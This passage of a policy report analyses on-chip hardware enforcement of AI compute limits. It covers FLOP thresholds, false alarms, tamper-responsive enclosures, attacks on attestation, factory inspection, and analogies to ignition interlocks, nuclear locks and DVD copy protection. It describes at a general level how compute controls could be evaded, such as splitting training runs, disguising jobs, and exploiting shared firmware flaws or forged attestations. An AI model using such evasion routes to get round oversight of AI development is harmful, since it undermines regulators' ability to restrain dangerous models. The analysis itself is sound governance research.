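The record also covers only the weights that were tested. According to Ansari, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and it is so widespread that regulators could not practically track it. Requiring a new evaluation after every change to the weights would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, but exempting small changes would let a developer add a dangerous ability after the test.

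A chip could decide on its own whether a model is safe only if the evaluation were automatic and resistant to deliberate cheating. Aarne and Petrie also accept partly manual evaluations, in which human testers question the model without seeing its technical details. Testers can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a fixed test cannot do. But people would then decide whether the model was safe, and the chip would only check for their signature.

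### Malicious purpose

A chip could not recognise malicious purpose however much testing improved. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches a computer system for software flaws. The system's owner and an intruder can run the same model on the same code and get the same list of flaws, which the owner wants so as to repair them and the intruder wants so as to break in. They write that maliciousness is not "an intrinsic property of the computation itself" and more often depends on what someone does with the result.

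A trusted third party could supply the missing context, for instance by confirming that the user owns the system. Aarne and Petrie note that this party would then have considerable power to decide who could run what.

Weapons raise the same problem. It would be difficult for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone, and harder still to detect whether the drone was delivering parcels or bombs.

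Chips can still restrict misuse indirectly. They could run only approved models with safeguards attached, or stop working when an authority refused to renew a known criminal's licence. A chip can enforce these rules because someone else has already judged the purpose, either when approving the model or when investigating the user. Where neither has happened, the chip cannot distinguish an attacker's job from anyone else's.

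### How a FLOP limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation allows increasingly dangerous models over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

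Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today. To finish the run in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed in practice. The table shows what the same ability would take later if the chips got no faster.

| Yearly fall in computation | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
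|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP (9,600 chips) | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP (1,100 chips) |
| 10 times | 10^25 FLOP (2,900 chips) | 10^23 FLOP (29 chips) |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP (480 chips) | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP (one chip, in 13 days) |

The range is so wide partly because the rate is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimate by finding the first model to reach a level of capability, then looking for later models that reached the same level with less training computation. This check works only for models whose training computation is known. Scores on general tests are also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is.

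*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that one rate of progress applies to every developer. It attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in larger runs, so a small developer may gain less than the headline rate suggests, and a cap on the largest runs might itself slow efficiency gains. The bottom row of the table is better read as a warning about uncertainty than as a forecast. But even at the slowest rate, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would be about 27 times too high after three years.

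Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold each year. A limit meant to cover only the leading models therefore has to rise, while one meant to block a particular ability has to fall. If the two limits started out equal, they would differ by a factor of at least 12 after one year. This explains why some critics want the EU to raise its threshold. Another critic, Alexander, cited by Ansari, considers the threshold obsolete because developers can now produce strong reasoning models with a fraction of the computation.

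Signed updates can change the threshold stored on the chips, but somebody still has to choose the new one. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

### When the check is wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a million computing jobs are forbidden, and that a check catches 99% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The check would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 legitimate jobs, so only about one flagged job in 100 would be forbidden.

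Under monitoring, an official asks about each flagged job. If each inquiry took two hours, the flags from all million jobs would create about a year's work for one person. Under on-chip enforcement, the chip stops each flagged job. If a stop cost the owner $10,000 on average, the false blocks would cost $10 million. Blocking would be worthwhile only if each forbidden job would otherwise have done more than $1 million of harm that an inquiry could not have prevented in time. A model capable of causing a catastrophe would easily meet that condition, but an attempted fraud might not.

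The check also has to produce one decision for the whole job. If each of 100,000 chips in a legitimate training run decided separately, with a 0.1% error rate, about 100 would stop. If every chip waits for the others at each step, that would halt the whole run.

Error rates depend heavily on the rule. A counter that overstated the total by 2% would wrongly stop an unevaluated model only if its true total was between about 9.8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and its developer could see the limit approaching. A program that classifies jobs will make far more mistakes. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests covering ten kinds of model. If such a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate jobs, a million legitimate jobs would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for methods that rely on power consumption alone.

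The 95% figure comes from data centres whose users were not trying to hide anything. O'Gara and colleagues expect violators to disguise their work by adding irrelevant calculations, or to split it among several data centres. A regulator could make the check more sensitive, but the check would then flag more legitimate jobs.

A large training run usually lasts long enough for an official to ask about it before the harm occurs. Blocking has a bigger advantage over questioning when the dangerous job takes only minutes, such as using a finished model to plan an attack. But a chip can't determine the purpose of these jobs, so false blocks would be most common among them, even though they are the jobs for which blocking is most needed. An appeal could release a legitimate job, but only after the chip had stopped it.

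### Chips outside the system

The rules would apply only to chips that contain the mechanism, which at first would exclude every AI chip already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by inspections and, where possible, a recall to fit older chips with the mechanism. They expect high coverage because relatively few companies own most of the chips, but they accept that nobody could conclusively prove that no government had a secret data centre.

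Consumer graphics cards, bought mainly for video games, are a more permanent gap. According to Aarne and Petrie, Nvidia's best gaming cards in 2025 were not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, and were arguably better value. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have already connected large numbers of these cards to train models, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Aarne and Petrie would still exempt them, because they think there are probably too few for a giant secret cluster and that anyone buying a large share would attract attention. They concede that small groups could still use the cards to fine-tune and run models. If that proved dangerous, restricting new cards would do little, because recalling the ones already sold would be impractical.

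Small clusters would also escape if the fallback ruleset exempted them, and several of them can contribute to one model. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP language model, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though competent violators might disguise that traffic.

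Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the model can then run on a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If someone published or stole a dangerous model's weights, the limit on training would no longer protect against it.

### Covering only the largest systems

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware could govern only the models that use the most computation. Aarne and Petrie argue that this will probably be enough. Methods that reduce the computation that small models need usually improve large models too, so the developers with the most computing power should continue to have the best models. They can then use those models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, the limit should move with the largest systems and does not need to block any particular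 ability permanently.

Barnett objects that an ability can be catastrophic even when it is no longer the most advanced. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a model with such an ability, limits on computation would probably be unworkable.

Much depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and an unmonitored group can manage 10^24 FLOP, which about 290 of the chips in the example could perform in 100 days. The group must wait for the requirement to fall by a factor of 100. That will take a little over four years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, or about 13 months if it falls by a factor of 60 each year.

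Four years might be enough time to find and fix the software flaws that a new model could exploit, but thirteen months might not be enough to prepare for an engineered disease, even with help from a better model. Aarne and Petrie's reply is therefore more convincing for dangers that only the newest systems pose, such as a company losing control of an unusually capable model. Against a terrorist who needs one particular ability, covering only the largest systems gains time, which helps only if someone uses it to build a defence.

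Barnett would try to lengthen the delay by restricting research that makes AI training more efficient, and suggests regular interviews with researchers as one way to enforce this. A guarantee processor cannot stop people from thinking of more efficient training methods. If AI systems could do the research themselves, they might also speed up progress just by running, without a large new training run for a chip to block.

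### Blocking a few cases and verifying the rest

Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can yet write a complete ruleset for a chip to enforce alone. Such a ruleset would have to classify any possible computation as dangerous or safe, including uses of AI that AI developers themselves don't fully understand. As a compromise, they propose that chips block the training of certain especially dangerous models, while developers of other powerful models would be expected to share verifiable results from safety and capability evaluations.

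For example, chips could block training beyond 10^27 FLOP. Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, they would let training continue, but the developer would have to prove which tests the model had taken and what it had scored. Experts could then examine the results and ask for more tests if a score looked suspiciously low. If their suspicion was mistaken, the developer would have to explain the score, but the training run would not be stopped.

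This leaves the arithmetic to the chips and the judgement to people, which is sensible given how unreliable evaluations are. But enforcement below the upper limit again depends on what happens to a developer who refuses to share results or ignores bad ones. If the model could already cause irreversible harm after 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit would be too high to prevent it. Regulators could lower the limit, but that would also stop more harmless models.

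Both limits would need regular revision. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to monitor the state of AI and renegotiate how much computing power can stay outside the system. They would also extend the chip registry to fairly weak data-centre chips, since registering them costs little. If small clusters turned out to be more dangerous than expected, officials would at least know where to find many of them.

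## Tampering, and why blocking still needs inspection

A chip that blocks forbidden training runs would sit in a building controlled by the company it is meant to restrict. The company could work on the chip in a laboratory for months, unobserved. If it managed to disconnect the guarantee processor or feed it false readings, it could carry out the forbidden runs. On-chip enforcement therefore needs hardware that resists tampering by its owner.

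### Seals, enclosures and self-destruction

The simplest protection is tamper-evident, meaning it shows when someone has interfered with the device. A seal breaks when somebody opens the case, and cameras can monitor the case between inspections, but neither keeps anyone out. A tamper-resistant enclosure is slow and difficult to open.

A tamper-responsive enclosure also reacts to attempts to tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options* (2025) surveys designs in which a mesh of fine conductors runs through the enclosure's walls, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors check for abnormal temperatures, voltages and radiation. A battery keeps the sensors running if the owner cuts the power.

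When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device can erase its secret keys. This protects data encrypted with those keys and stops the device from signing further attestations. But a developer who only wants computing power doesn't need attestations if the chip still runs. To enforce a rule, the device would have to disable the chip permanently before the owner got past the guarantee processor. It could do this with a voltage surge, or by irreversibly changing thousands of tiny connections inside the chip.

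The relevant security standard is FIPS 140, which the US government uses to certify devices that hold cryptographic keys at one of four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence. Level 4, the highest, requires a complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unencrypted keys. The device must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Even level 4 is designed to protect secrets, so a device could meet it and still have a working processor after its keys are erased.

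In April 2025 only four devices held the top rating, all sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone has broken an older IBM model. *Technical Options* concludes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small devices that store keys. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat to its wall. Chips break, too, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3. A manufacturer could seal a whole rack with spare chips inside, which would be quicker to design than an enclosure for each chip. But an attacker who opened one enclosure would gain many chips.

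False alarms would be expensive if the tamper response destroyed the chip. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth about $4.5 million at $45,000 each. If a single electrical fault triggered every enclosure, the loss would be $4.5 billion. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

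### One chip or every chip

Some attacks exploit a flaw that all the chips share, while others have to be repeated on each chip, which means thousands of times for a large training run.

The 100,000 chips in the earlier example reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. An owner willing to wait 100 days needs only 29,000. Suppose the owner has ten workbenches, each of which can be used to tamper with one chip a day, and that half of the attempts trigger self-destruction. The owner would gain five usable chips a day, so collecting 29,000 would take about 16 years and destroy another 29,000, worth $1.3 billion. With 100 workbenches, the work would still take 19 months, and the owner would have to trust many more employees to keep quiet.

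Now suppose the owner finds a bug in the firmware that lets it switch off the rules. Every chip runs the same firmware, so the same attack works on all 100,000. Finding the bug might take a large team several years, but the owner would need to find it only once and could then start the run almost immediately.

An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to whether prevention will work. If owners unlock 1% of 100,000 chips, those 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But if there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw shared by all the chips, there is nearly a 10% chance that the whole system will fail within a decade.

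A shared flaw can also lie outside the firmware. The ruleset might contain a loophole, a factory might add a backdoor, or a thief might steal the keys that authorise licences and updates. *Technical Options* gives another example, an enclosure that would make the chip's essential firmware unreadable if opened. One rogue employee at the manufacturer could defeat this protection on every device by leaking a copy of the firmware.

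A signed update can repair some of these flaws, but an owner who has already taken control of the firmware can ignore both updates and expired licences. A flaw in the circuits would last for years, until new chips replaced the old ones. One safeguard is to give each device several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and compare their results, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to defeat enforcement.

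Ansari expects commercial violators to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would probably be too expensive even for them. Ansari therefore considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it could affect an entire production run.

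Some rules, however, may fail if a single chip is compromised. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a dangerous model is allowed to run only on approved chips, an attacker who defeats one of them might be able to extract the weights. Once extracted, the weights are easy to copy. An enclosure strong enough to enforce a limit on training may therefore be too weak to keep a model contained.

### The record of protected computing

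Cloud companies already sell hardware protection against the people who control the machine. With confidential computing, a processor encrypts a customer's work in memory and signs a statement of what it is running, called an attestation, so the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company. A regulator relying on attestations from a developer's data centre would be in much the same position as that customer. Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since the start of 2025.

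According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google reported a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors check the signature on their microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. An attacker could use the weakness to load malicious microcode.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, which lets attackers forge attestations. SC Media reported that attackers could also use the stolen keys to undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that described the attack as cheap and simple and said it defeated the latest protections of all three chipmakers.

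The attacker needs physical access to the machine, and both processor makers had excluded such attacks from their security guarantees. Intel (2025) said the research did not change this position. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Their answer was the same in September 2026, when researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack called DDRop. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and equipment that costs less than $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers could take full control of protected work and forge attestations on Intel's current system, while the effect on AMD's was more limited. The weakness is in the hardware,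 so no simple software patch will remove it.

Hardware with such a weakness can stay in use for a long time. Intel plans to drop one of the affected features, its older SGX, after its next generation of server processors. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s and does not cite security as a reason for dropping SGX.

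A regulator could not exclude physical attacks in the same way, because the owner of the building is the one who might carry them out. These attacks show that today's attestations are weak evidence when the owner of the machine has a reason to lie. A flexHEG device might resist them, since its enclosure is meant to prevent this kind of access.

An enclosure would not help against a flaw that attackers can exploit through software alone. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a flaw in AMD's system that lets whoever controls the server's software read and change protected data and forge valid attestation reports, although AMD designed the system to withstand such an attacker. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported it in November, along with a second attack that exposes protected data. For on-chip enforcement, a flaw like Mior would be more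 alarming than one that requires opening an enclosure, because the owner could exploit it through software.

A genuine attestation can come from a different machine than the one a customer is sending data to. In July 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a customer could check a legitimate server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A regulator would also need to know which machine it was communicating with, not just what software that machine was running.

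### Watching the factory

The owner might not need to tamper with a chip that was compromised at the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body, the participating states or both to oversee production. Cameras and resident observers would monitor the factories, and the manufacturing equipment could be locked so that it produced only the approved guarantee processor. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each processor. Finished devices would ship in tamper-evident packaging, and customers would receive devices chosen at random so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

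Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for more thorough tests. They would attack some of these to see whether they disabled themselves, and image the circuits of others to compare them with the approved design. If somebody had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 compromised devices, the chance of detection would rise above 99%, but with 100 it would be only about 10%. Sampling is thus much better at catching a plot to supply a whole training cluster than one to supply a few devices for stealing models. It also works only if inspectors can recognise a compromised device when they examine one.

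Checking a sample of devices against the approved design cannot reveal a flaw in that design, because every device would match the design. Reviewers would have to find the flaw in the plans, and Aarne and Petrie note that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or processor logic. They suggest opening the design to public scrutiny, paying people who find flaws, and giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack.

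Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version of this oversight would probably make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. No one has tried it on AI chips, so this is a judgement about how the safeguards would combine. The factories would also need permanent monitoring, no matter what the chips could later block by themselves.

### The inspections that remain

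Dalrymple originally envisioned flexHEG working without inspectors. Petrie and colleagues give several reasons why early versions will probably fall short of that, besides the fact that chips cannot check some rules automatically. For example, permanent limits on future rules would need a layer of firmware that nobody could update, so its designers would have to get it right the first time.

The original vision also assumes that the tamper protection, the rule checks and the update system are all essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could justify such trust before the devices had been widely used. They conclude that occasional physical inspections are probably necessary in practice at first. To find the chips, inspectors need a registry of owners and locations, which reduces some of the privacy that the design was meant to protect.

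Aarne and Petrie list three conditions for doing without the registry. Every device would have to be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself irreparably when attacked. The mechanism would always have to block violations, so that nobody had to rely on punishment. And chips without the mechanism would have to be of no concern. Aarne and Petrie think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when governments first came to depend on flexHEG.

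Blocking makes inspection easier. Inspectors can check the enclosures and serial numbers without learning what the chips are computing, and they need only a small sample to detect widespread tampering. If an owner has opened 29,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks ten at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If the owner has opened 1,000, the inspector must check about 300 for a 95% chance. But if the owner has opened a single chip to steal a model, checking 300 gives only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

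These figures assume that tampering leaves visible traces and that the owner presents all its chips. An owner might hide chips it has tampered with and report them lost or broken. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Each device could also record when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain those periods.

A flaw in the firmware could unlock every chip at once while leaving the seals intact, so inspectors who looked only at the hardware would miss it. They would need evidence from outside the compromised devices, such as a data centre's electricity use. If the chips reported that they were idle while the building drew enough power for a large training run, something would be wrong.

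On-chip enforcement can therefore reduce monitoring and make it less intrusive, but some monitoring has to continue as long as the chips might fail. Officials must also be able to act on what they find, because finding a chip that its guarantee processor no longer controls does not stop it.

### Settling for evidence of tampering

If inspections are needed anyway, a government could start with devices that only reveal tampering. Ansari argues that this is the right standard and compares it to the assurance international inspectors seek at nuclear sites. The hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and it should ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence others can find.

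Tamper-evident enclosures would probably be simpler and quicker to build, because they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They would also never destroy an honest owner's chips by mistake. *Technical Options* makes them the first of its proposed research projects and estimates that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. The project would draw on the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating seals across a large share of a data centre unnoticed would be much harder.

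This may be enough for verification. A developer who wants others to believe its claims has to show them intact seals, because others can't rely on those claims if a seal is broken.

The cheaper design is much weaker at preventing violations, because breaking the seal doesn't stop the chip. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and an owner can remove the guarantee processors from all 100,000 chips in a month. If the owner begins just after a visit, it can finish the 29-day run a month before the inspectors return. Cameras would reveal the tampering sooner, and cutting the video feed would prompt an immediate visit. But officials would still have to reach the site and stop the run in time, or rely on the threat of a penalty to deter the owner from starting.

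That threat might deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose. *Technical Options* uses the term "covert adversaries" for violators like this, who cheat only if they expect to hide it. An overt adversary, such as a state that has decided to break an agreement openly, does not care whether the seals reveal tampering. Tamper-evident hardware therefore offers the least protection against the powerful states that on-chip enforcement was meant to restrain.

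Some designs fall between the two. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could use ordinary locks, seals and sensors, and wipe a chip's memory and start-up code when they detected unauthorised access. A capable owner might eventually restore the code and get the chips working again, but the run could not start until then, which would give inspectors more time to arrive.

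## What happened when other machines were built to block violations

No AI chip with a general ruleset has a record of use, so the evidence on prevention comes from older machines. Engineers have built cars that won't start for a drunk driver, nuclear weapons that won't arm without a code, discs that play only on approved players, and cars that automatically keep to the speed limit. Researchers have studied the drunk-driving devices most thoroughly and compared them with the usual penalty, licence suspension.

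### Ignition interlocks

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester that keeps a car's engine from starting if the driver's reading is above a set level. That level is usually 0.02 to 0.04 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, compared with a legal driving limit of 0.08 in most American states. Courts and licensing agencies order the devices for people convicted of drunk driving. Because a sober friend could take the first test for a drunk driver, the driver must take further tests during the journey, and some models photograph whoever is blowing. In California the installer must recalibrate the device every 60 days.

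Early prototypes of the ignition interlock tested the driver's reactions instead of breath alcohol. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reports that normal performance varied so much that these machines wrongly failed many people. Breath alcohol works better because the machine can measure it directly. Similarly, a chip can count FLOP more reliably than it can determine what a computation is for. But a rule based on breath alcohol is narrower, and an interlock will start the car for a driver who has taken drugs but not drunk alcohol.

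Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a review of the research up to 2002, found ten controlled trials and only one that assigned drivers at random. That trial took place in Maryland and involved 1,387 people with several drunk-driving offences. Half had to fit an interlock for a year. The others received the usual treatment, which forbade them to drink at all before driving and made them report to a probation officer. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* reports that 17 of the 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended in the first year, against 46 of 689 in the other group. That is a reduction of 64%, with a margin of error from 37% to 79%, even though only 64% of the eligible drivers had fitted the device.

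The benefit ended when the interlocks were removed. *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov, 2026) reports that, among drivers who had not reoffended in the first year, 3.5% of the interlock group reoffended in the second, compared with 2.6% of the others. Over both years, 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the others reoffended, a reduction of about 35%. Elder and colleagues, who reviewed 15 studies, also found that re-arrest rates returned to normal after removal. A few later studies found some lasting effect, but most of the evidence suggests that interlocks block drunk driving without teaching drivers to avoid it.

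### Interlocks compared with losing a licence

Many drivers with suspended licences keep driving, because a suspension forbids all driving but doesn't physically prevent it. An ignition interlock does physically prevent drunk driving, but only in the car where it is installed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Specific Deterrent Evaluation of the Ignition Interlock Pilot Program in California* (2016) compared the two. First offenders who drove with an interlock had a 73% lower rate of new drunk-driving convictions than suspended drivers during the first six months, and a 43% lower rate during the next six.

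From about the seventh month, drivers with interlocks also crashed at nearly double the rate of suspended drivers, probably because they were driving more. The department did not separate crashes involving alcohol from the rest. Still, the result shows a drawback of blocking only drunk driving. Risky drivers with an interlock can still crash when sober, whereas a suspension keeps some of them off the road even if it is poorly obeyed.

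The comparison has another weakness, because drivers who agree to an interlock may be more careful to begin with. The department also compared everyone convicted in the four pilot counties, whether or not they had fitted a device, with similar offenders elsewhere, and found no reduction in reoffending.

Hedin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a change in California's rules. In 2019 the state began requiring interlocks statewide for repeat offenders and people who had injured someone, just as the pilot covering every offender in the four counties expired. Installation therefore rose in 54 counties and fell in four, a relative change of about 25 percentage points that was unrelated to how careful individual drivers were. From the accompanying changes in reoffending, they estimate that fitting an interlock within two years of arrest cuts the chance of a new drunk-driving arrest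 by 17% and of an alcohol-related crash by 25%. Both effects are far smaller than the 64% from Maryland's first year.

Studies of whole states report larger benefits than this might suggest. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) compared American states other than California between 2001 and 2019, using fatal crashes without a drunk driver as a baseline to allow for changes in traffic and car safety. States that required interlocks for every convicted drunk driver had 26% fewer drunk drivers involved in fatal crashes than states that required none. Laws covering only repeat offenders and drivers with very high alcohol readings were associated with a 20% reduction, and laws covering only repeat offenders were associated with a 9% reduction. AAA (2026), the American motoring organisation, cites the 26% figure in its campaign for laws covering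 every convicted drunk driver, and estimates that they would save 716 lives a year in the states that lack them.

The devices themselves can hardly explain a fall of 26%. Elder and colleagues put the share of fatally injured drinking drivers with an earlier conviction at 35% to 40%. Suppose that all of these people were under an interlock order at the time, that half of them complied, and that the device cut their drunk driving by 64%. Deaths would then fall by at most

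0.40 × 0.5 × 0.64 ≈ 13%

and in reality by less, since many of the convictions were years old. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an expensive and embarrassing interlock deters people who have never had one. If so, much of the benefit of this preventive device comes from its use as a punishment. The states with strict laws may also have policed drunk driving harder, which the study could not measure. Other national studies, using different methods, found reductions of 7% and 15%.

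### The penalties behind the interlock

An alcohol interlock works only if it is installed, and many offenders avoid installing one. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that generally only 10% to 20% of offenders choose an interlock over a short licence suspension. When a court or licensing agency orders one, roughly half install it. Some drivers evade the requirement by telling the authorities that they don't own a car and then driving one registered to somebody else, according to The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. Courts in Santa Fe, New Mexico, for a time put offenders who refused an interlock under house arrest, and compliance there reached nearly 75%, against about 50% across the state.

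Some drivers try to get around ignition interlocks even after they are installed. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Ignition Interlock Pilot Program Evaluation* (2012) found that 21% of drivers with interlocks had tampered with them at least once, and that those drivers averaged 11.6 attempts. Another 8% started the car fewer than ten times a month, which suggests that some of them were driving another car.

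A second randomised trial in Maryland tested whether supervision helps. Every driver had an interlock, but for one group officials also read the device's records and responded to failed tests by sending warning letters, inspecting more often and eventually threatening to take away the licence. That group broke the rules 25% to 30% less often. Even so, Hedin and colleagues report that most states do not monitor the records. The GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, counts 33 states that extend the interlock period after certain violations (GHSA, 2023).

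Interlock records are useful partly because drivers with many blocked starts are more likely to reoffend after the interlock is removed. *Ignition Interlock Monthly Data Reports* (Fulkerson, 2009) found that interlocks in Arkansas had stopped 44.6% of their users from driving drunk at least once. Records from AI chips could provide similar evidence. If a developer's chips repeatedly stopped unevaluated runs just short of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have a good reason to visit.

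Courts may also regard a preventive device as a punishment. Blom and Weijters (2024) explain in *Short-Term Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programme* that the Netherlands stopped imposing interlocks in 2014 because the programme punished people twice for the same facts, and because the licensing agency could not adjust it for drivers it affected much more severely than others. Restrictions that a manufacturer builds into every chip would avoid the objection about double punishment, since they don't follow from an offence, but refusing one company's operating licence after a violation might not avoid it.

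### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Without the code, the circuits that prepare the weapon for firing stay disabled. The earliest type took a four-digit code, according to a government description published by The President and the Bomb, a website on the history of nuclear command. A thief entering one code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours, so later types locked up after a few wrong attempts.

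Some nuclear weapons can disable themselves. With command disablement, the crew enters an instruction that wrecks critical components. Active protection does this automatically when sensors detect tampering. It could, for example, fire the weapon's conventional explosives in the wrong sequence. A nuclear explosion depends on their precise timing, so this would destroy the weapon without a nuclear blast. The proposal to make AI chips destroy themselves uses the same idea.

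The locks were a response to American worries about weapons stationed with NATO allies. Around 1960, members of Congress visited European bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. After reading their report, President Kennedy halted the spread of weapons to the allies, and Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, rushed to develop a coded lock. The *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb lists a June 1962 memorandum on permissive links for NATO's weapons and another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority.

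Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, lists the people the locks are meant to stop: terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged American officers, and allies with plans of their own. Military law can deter a sane officer but does little to deter the others, and nobody could intervene in the minutes between arming and detonation. This is close to a case where only prevention is adequate.

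Governments facing the same irreversible harm made different choices. American missile submarines had no coded locks on their nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and a launch instead required several crew members to act together. Until 1998, Britain's air force armed its nuclear bombs with a simple cylindrical key, like one for a bicycle lock, the BBC reported in 2007. The Royal Navy had rejected coded locks, arguing that its officers would not disobey orders.

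The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also had reservations about the locks. They argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force later set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a lost code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force defeated a lock it was in charge of without changing the hardware.

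Nobody can say how much the locks have reduced the danger, since there has been no known unauthorised explosion of a nuclear weapon with or without a lock. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, acknowledges in a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022) that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The design of the locks remains mostly secret, so outsiders can't judge how well they would resist an expert with a stolen weapon.

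A permissive action link on a nuclear weapon checks only whether the user is authorized. It will arm the weapon for a president who is mentally unfit as well as for one responding to an attack. An operating licence for AI chips would have the same limitation. A bigger problem for chips is that the company being regulated would hold them. Soldiers guard nuclear weapons around the clock, and a thief might have only hours to defeat the lock before a search party arrived. An AI company would have the chips in its own building for years, with nobody looking for them.

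### Copy protection

Film studios were more like a chip regulator, because they had to sell the protected product to the people they distrusted. From the late 1990s they encrypted films on DVD and gave decryption keys only to makers of approved players, which were supposed to prevent copying. In 1999 programmers found a key that the maker of one software player had hidden badly, and they published DeCSS, a small program that decrypted the discs.

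After that, anyone could copy a film by downloading the first attackers' program, without having to understand the encryption themselves. The studios couldn't change the encryption, because millions of honest customers owned players that only worked with the old system. A copied film was also permanently unprotected, so one copy could supply the whole internet.

Blu-ray, the next generation of discs, let the industry revoke a compromised key so that newer films would not play with it. Attackers published a key in 2007. The industry revoked it, and attackers soon published another. Revocation protected some new films for a while, but not those already on sale.

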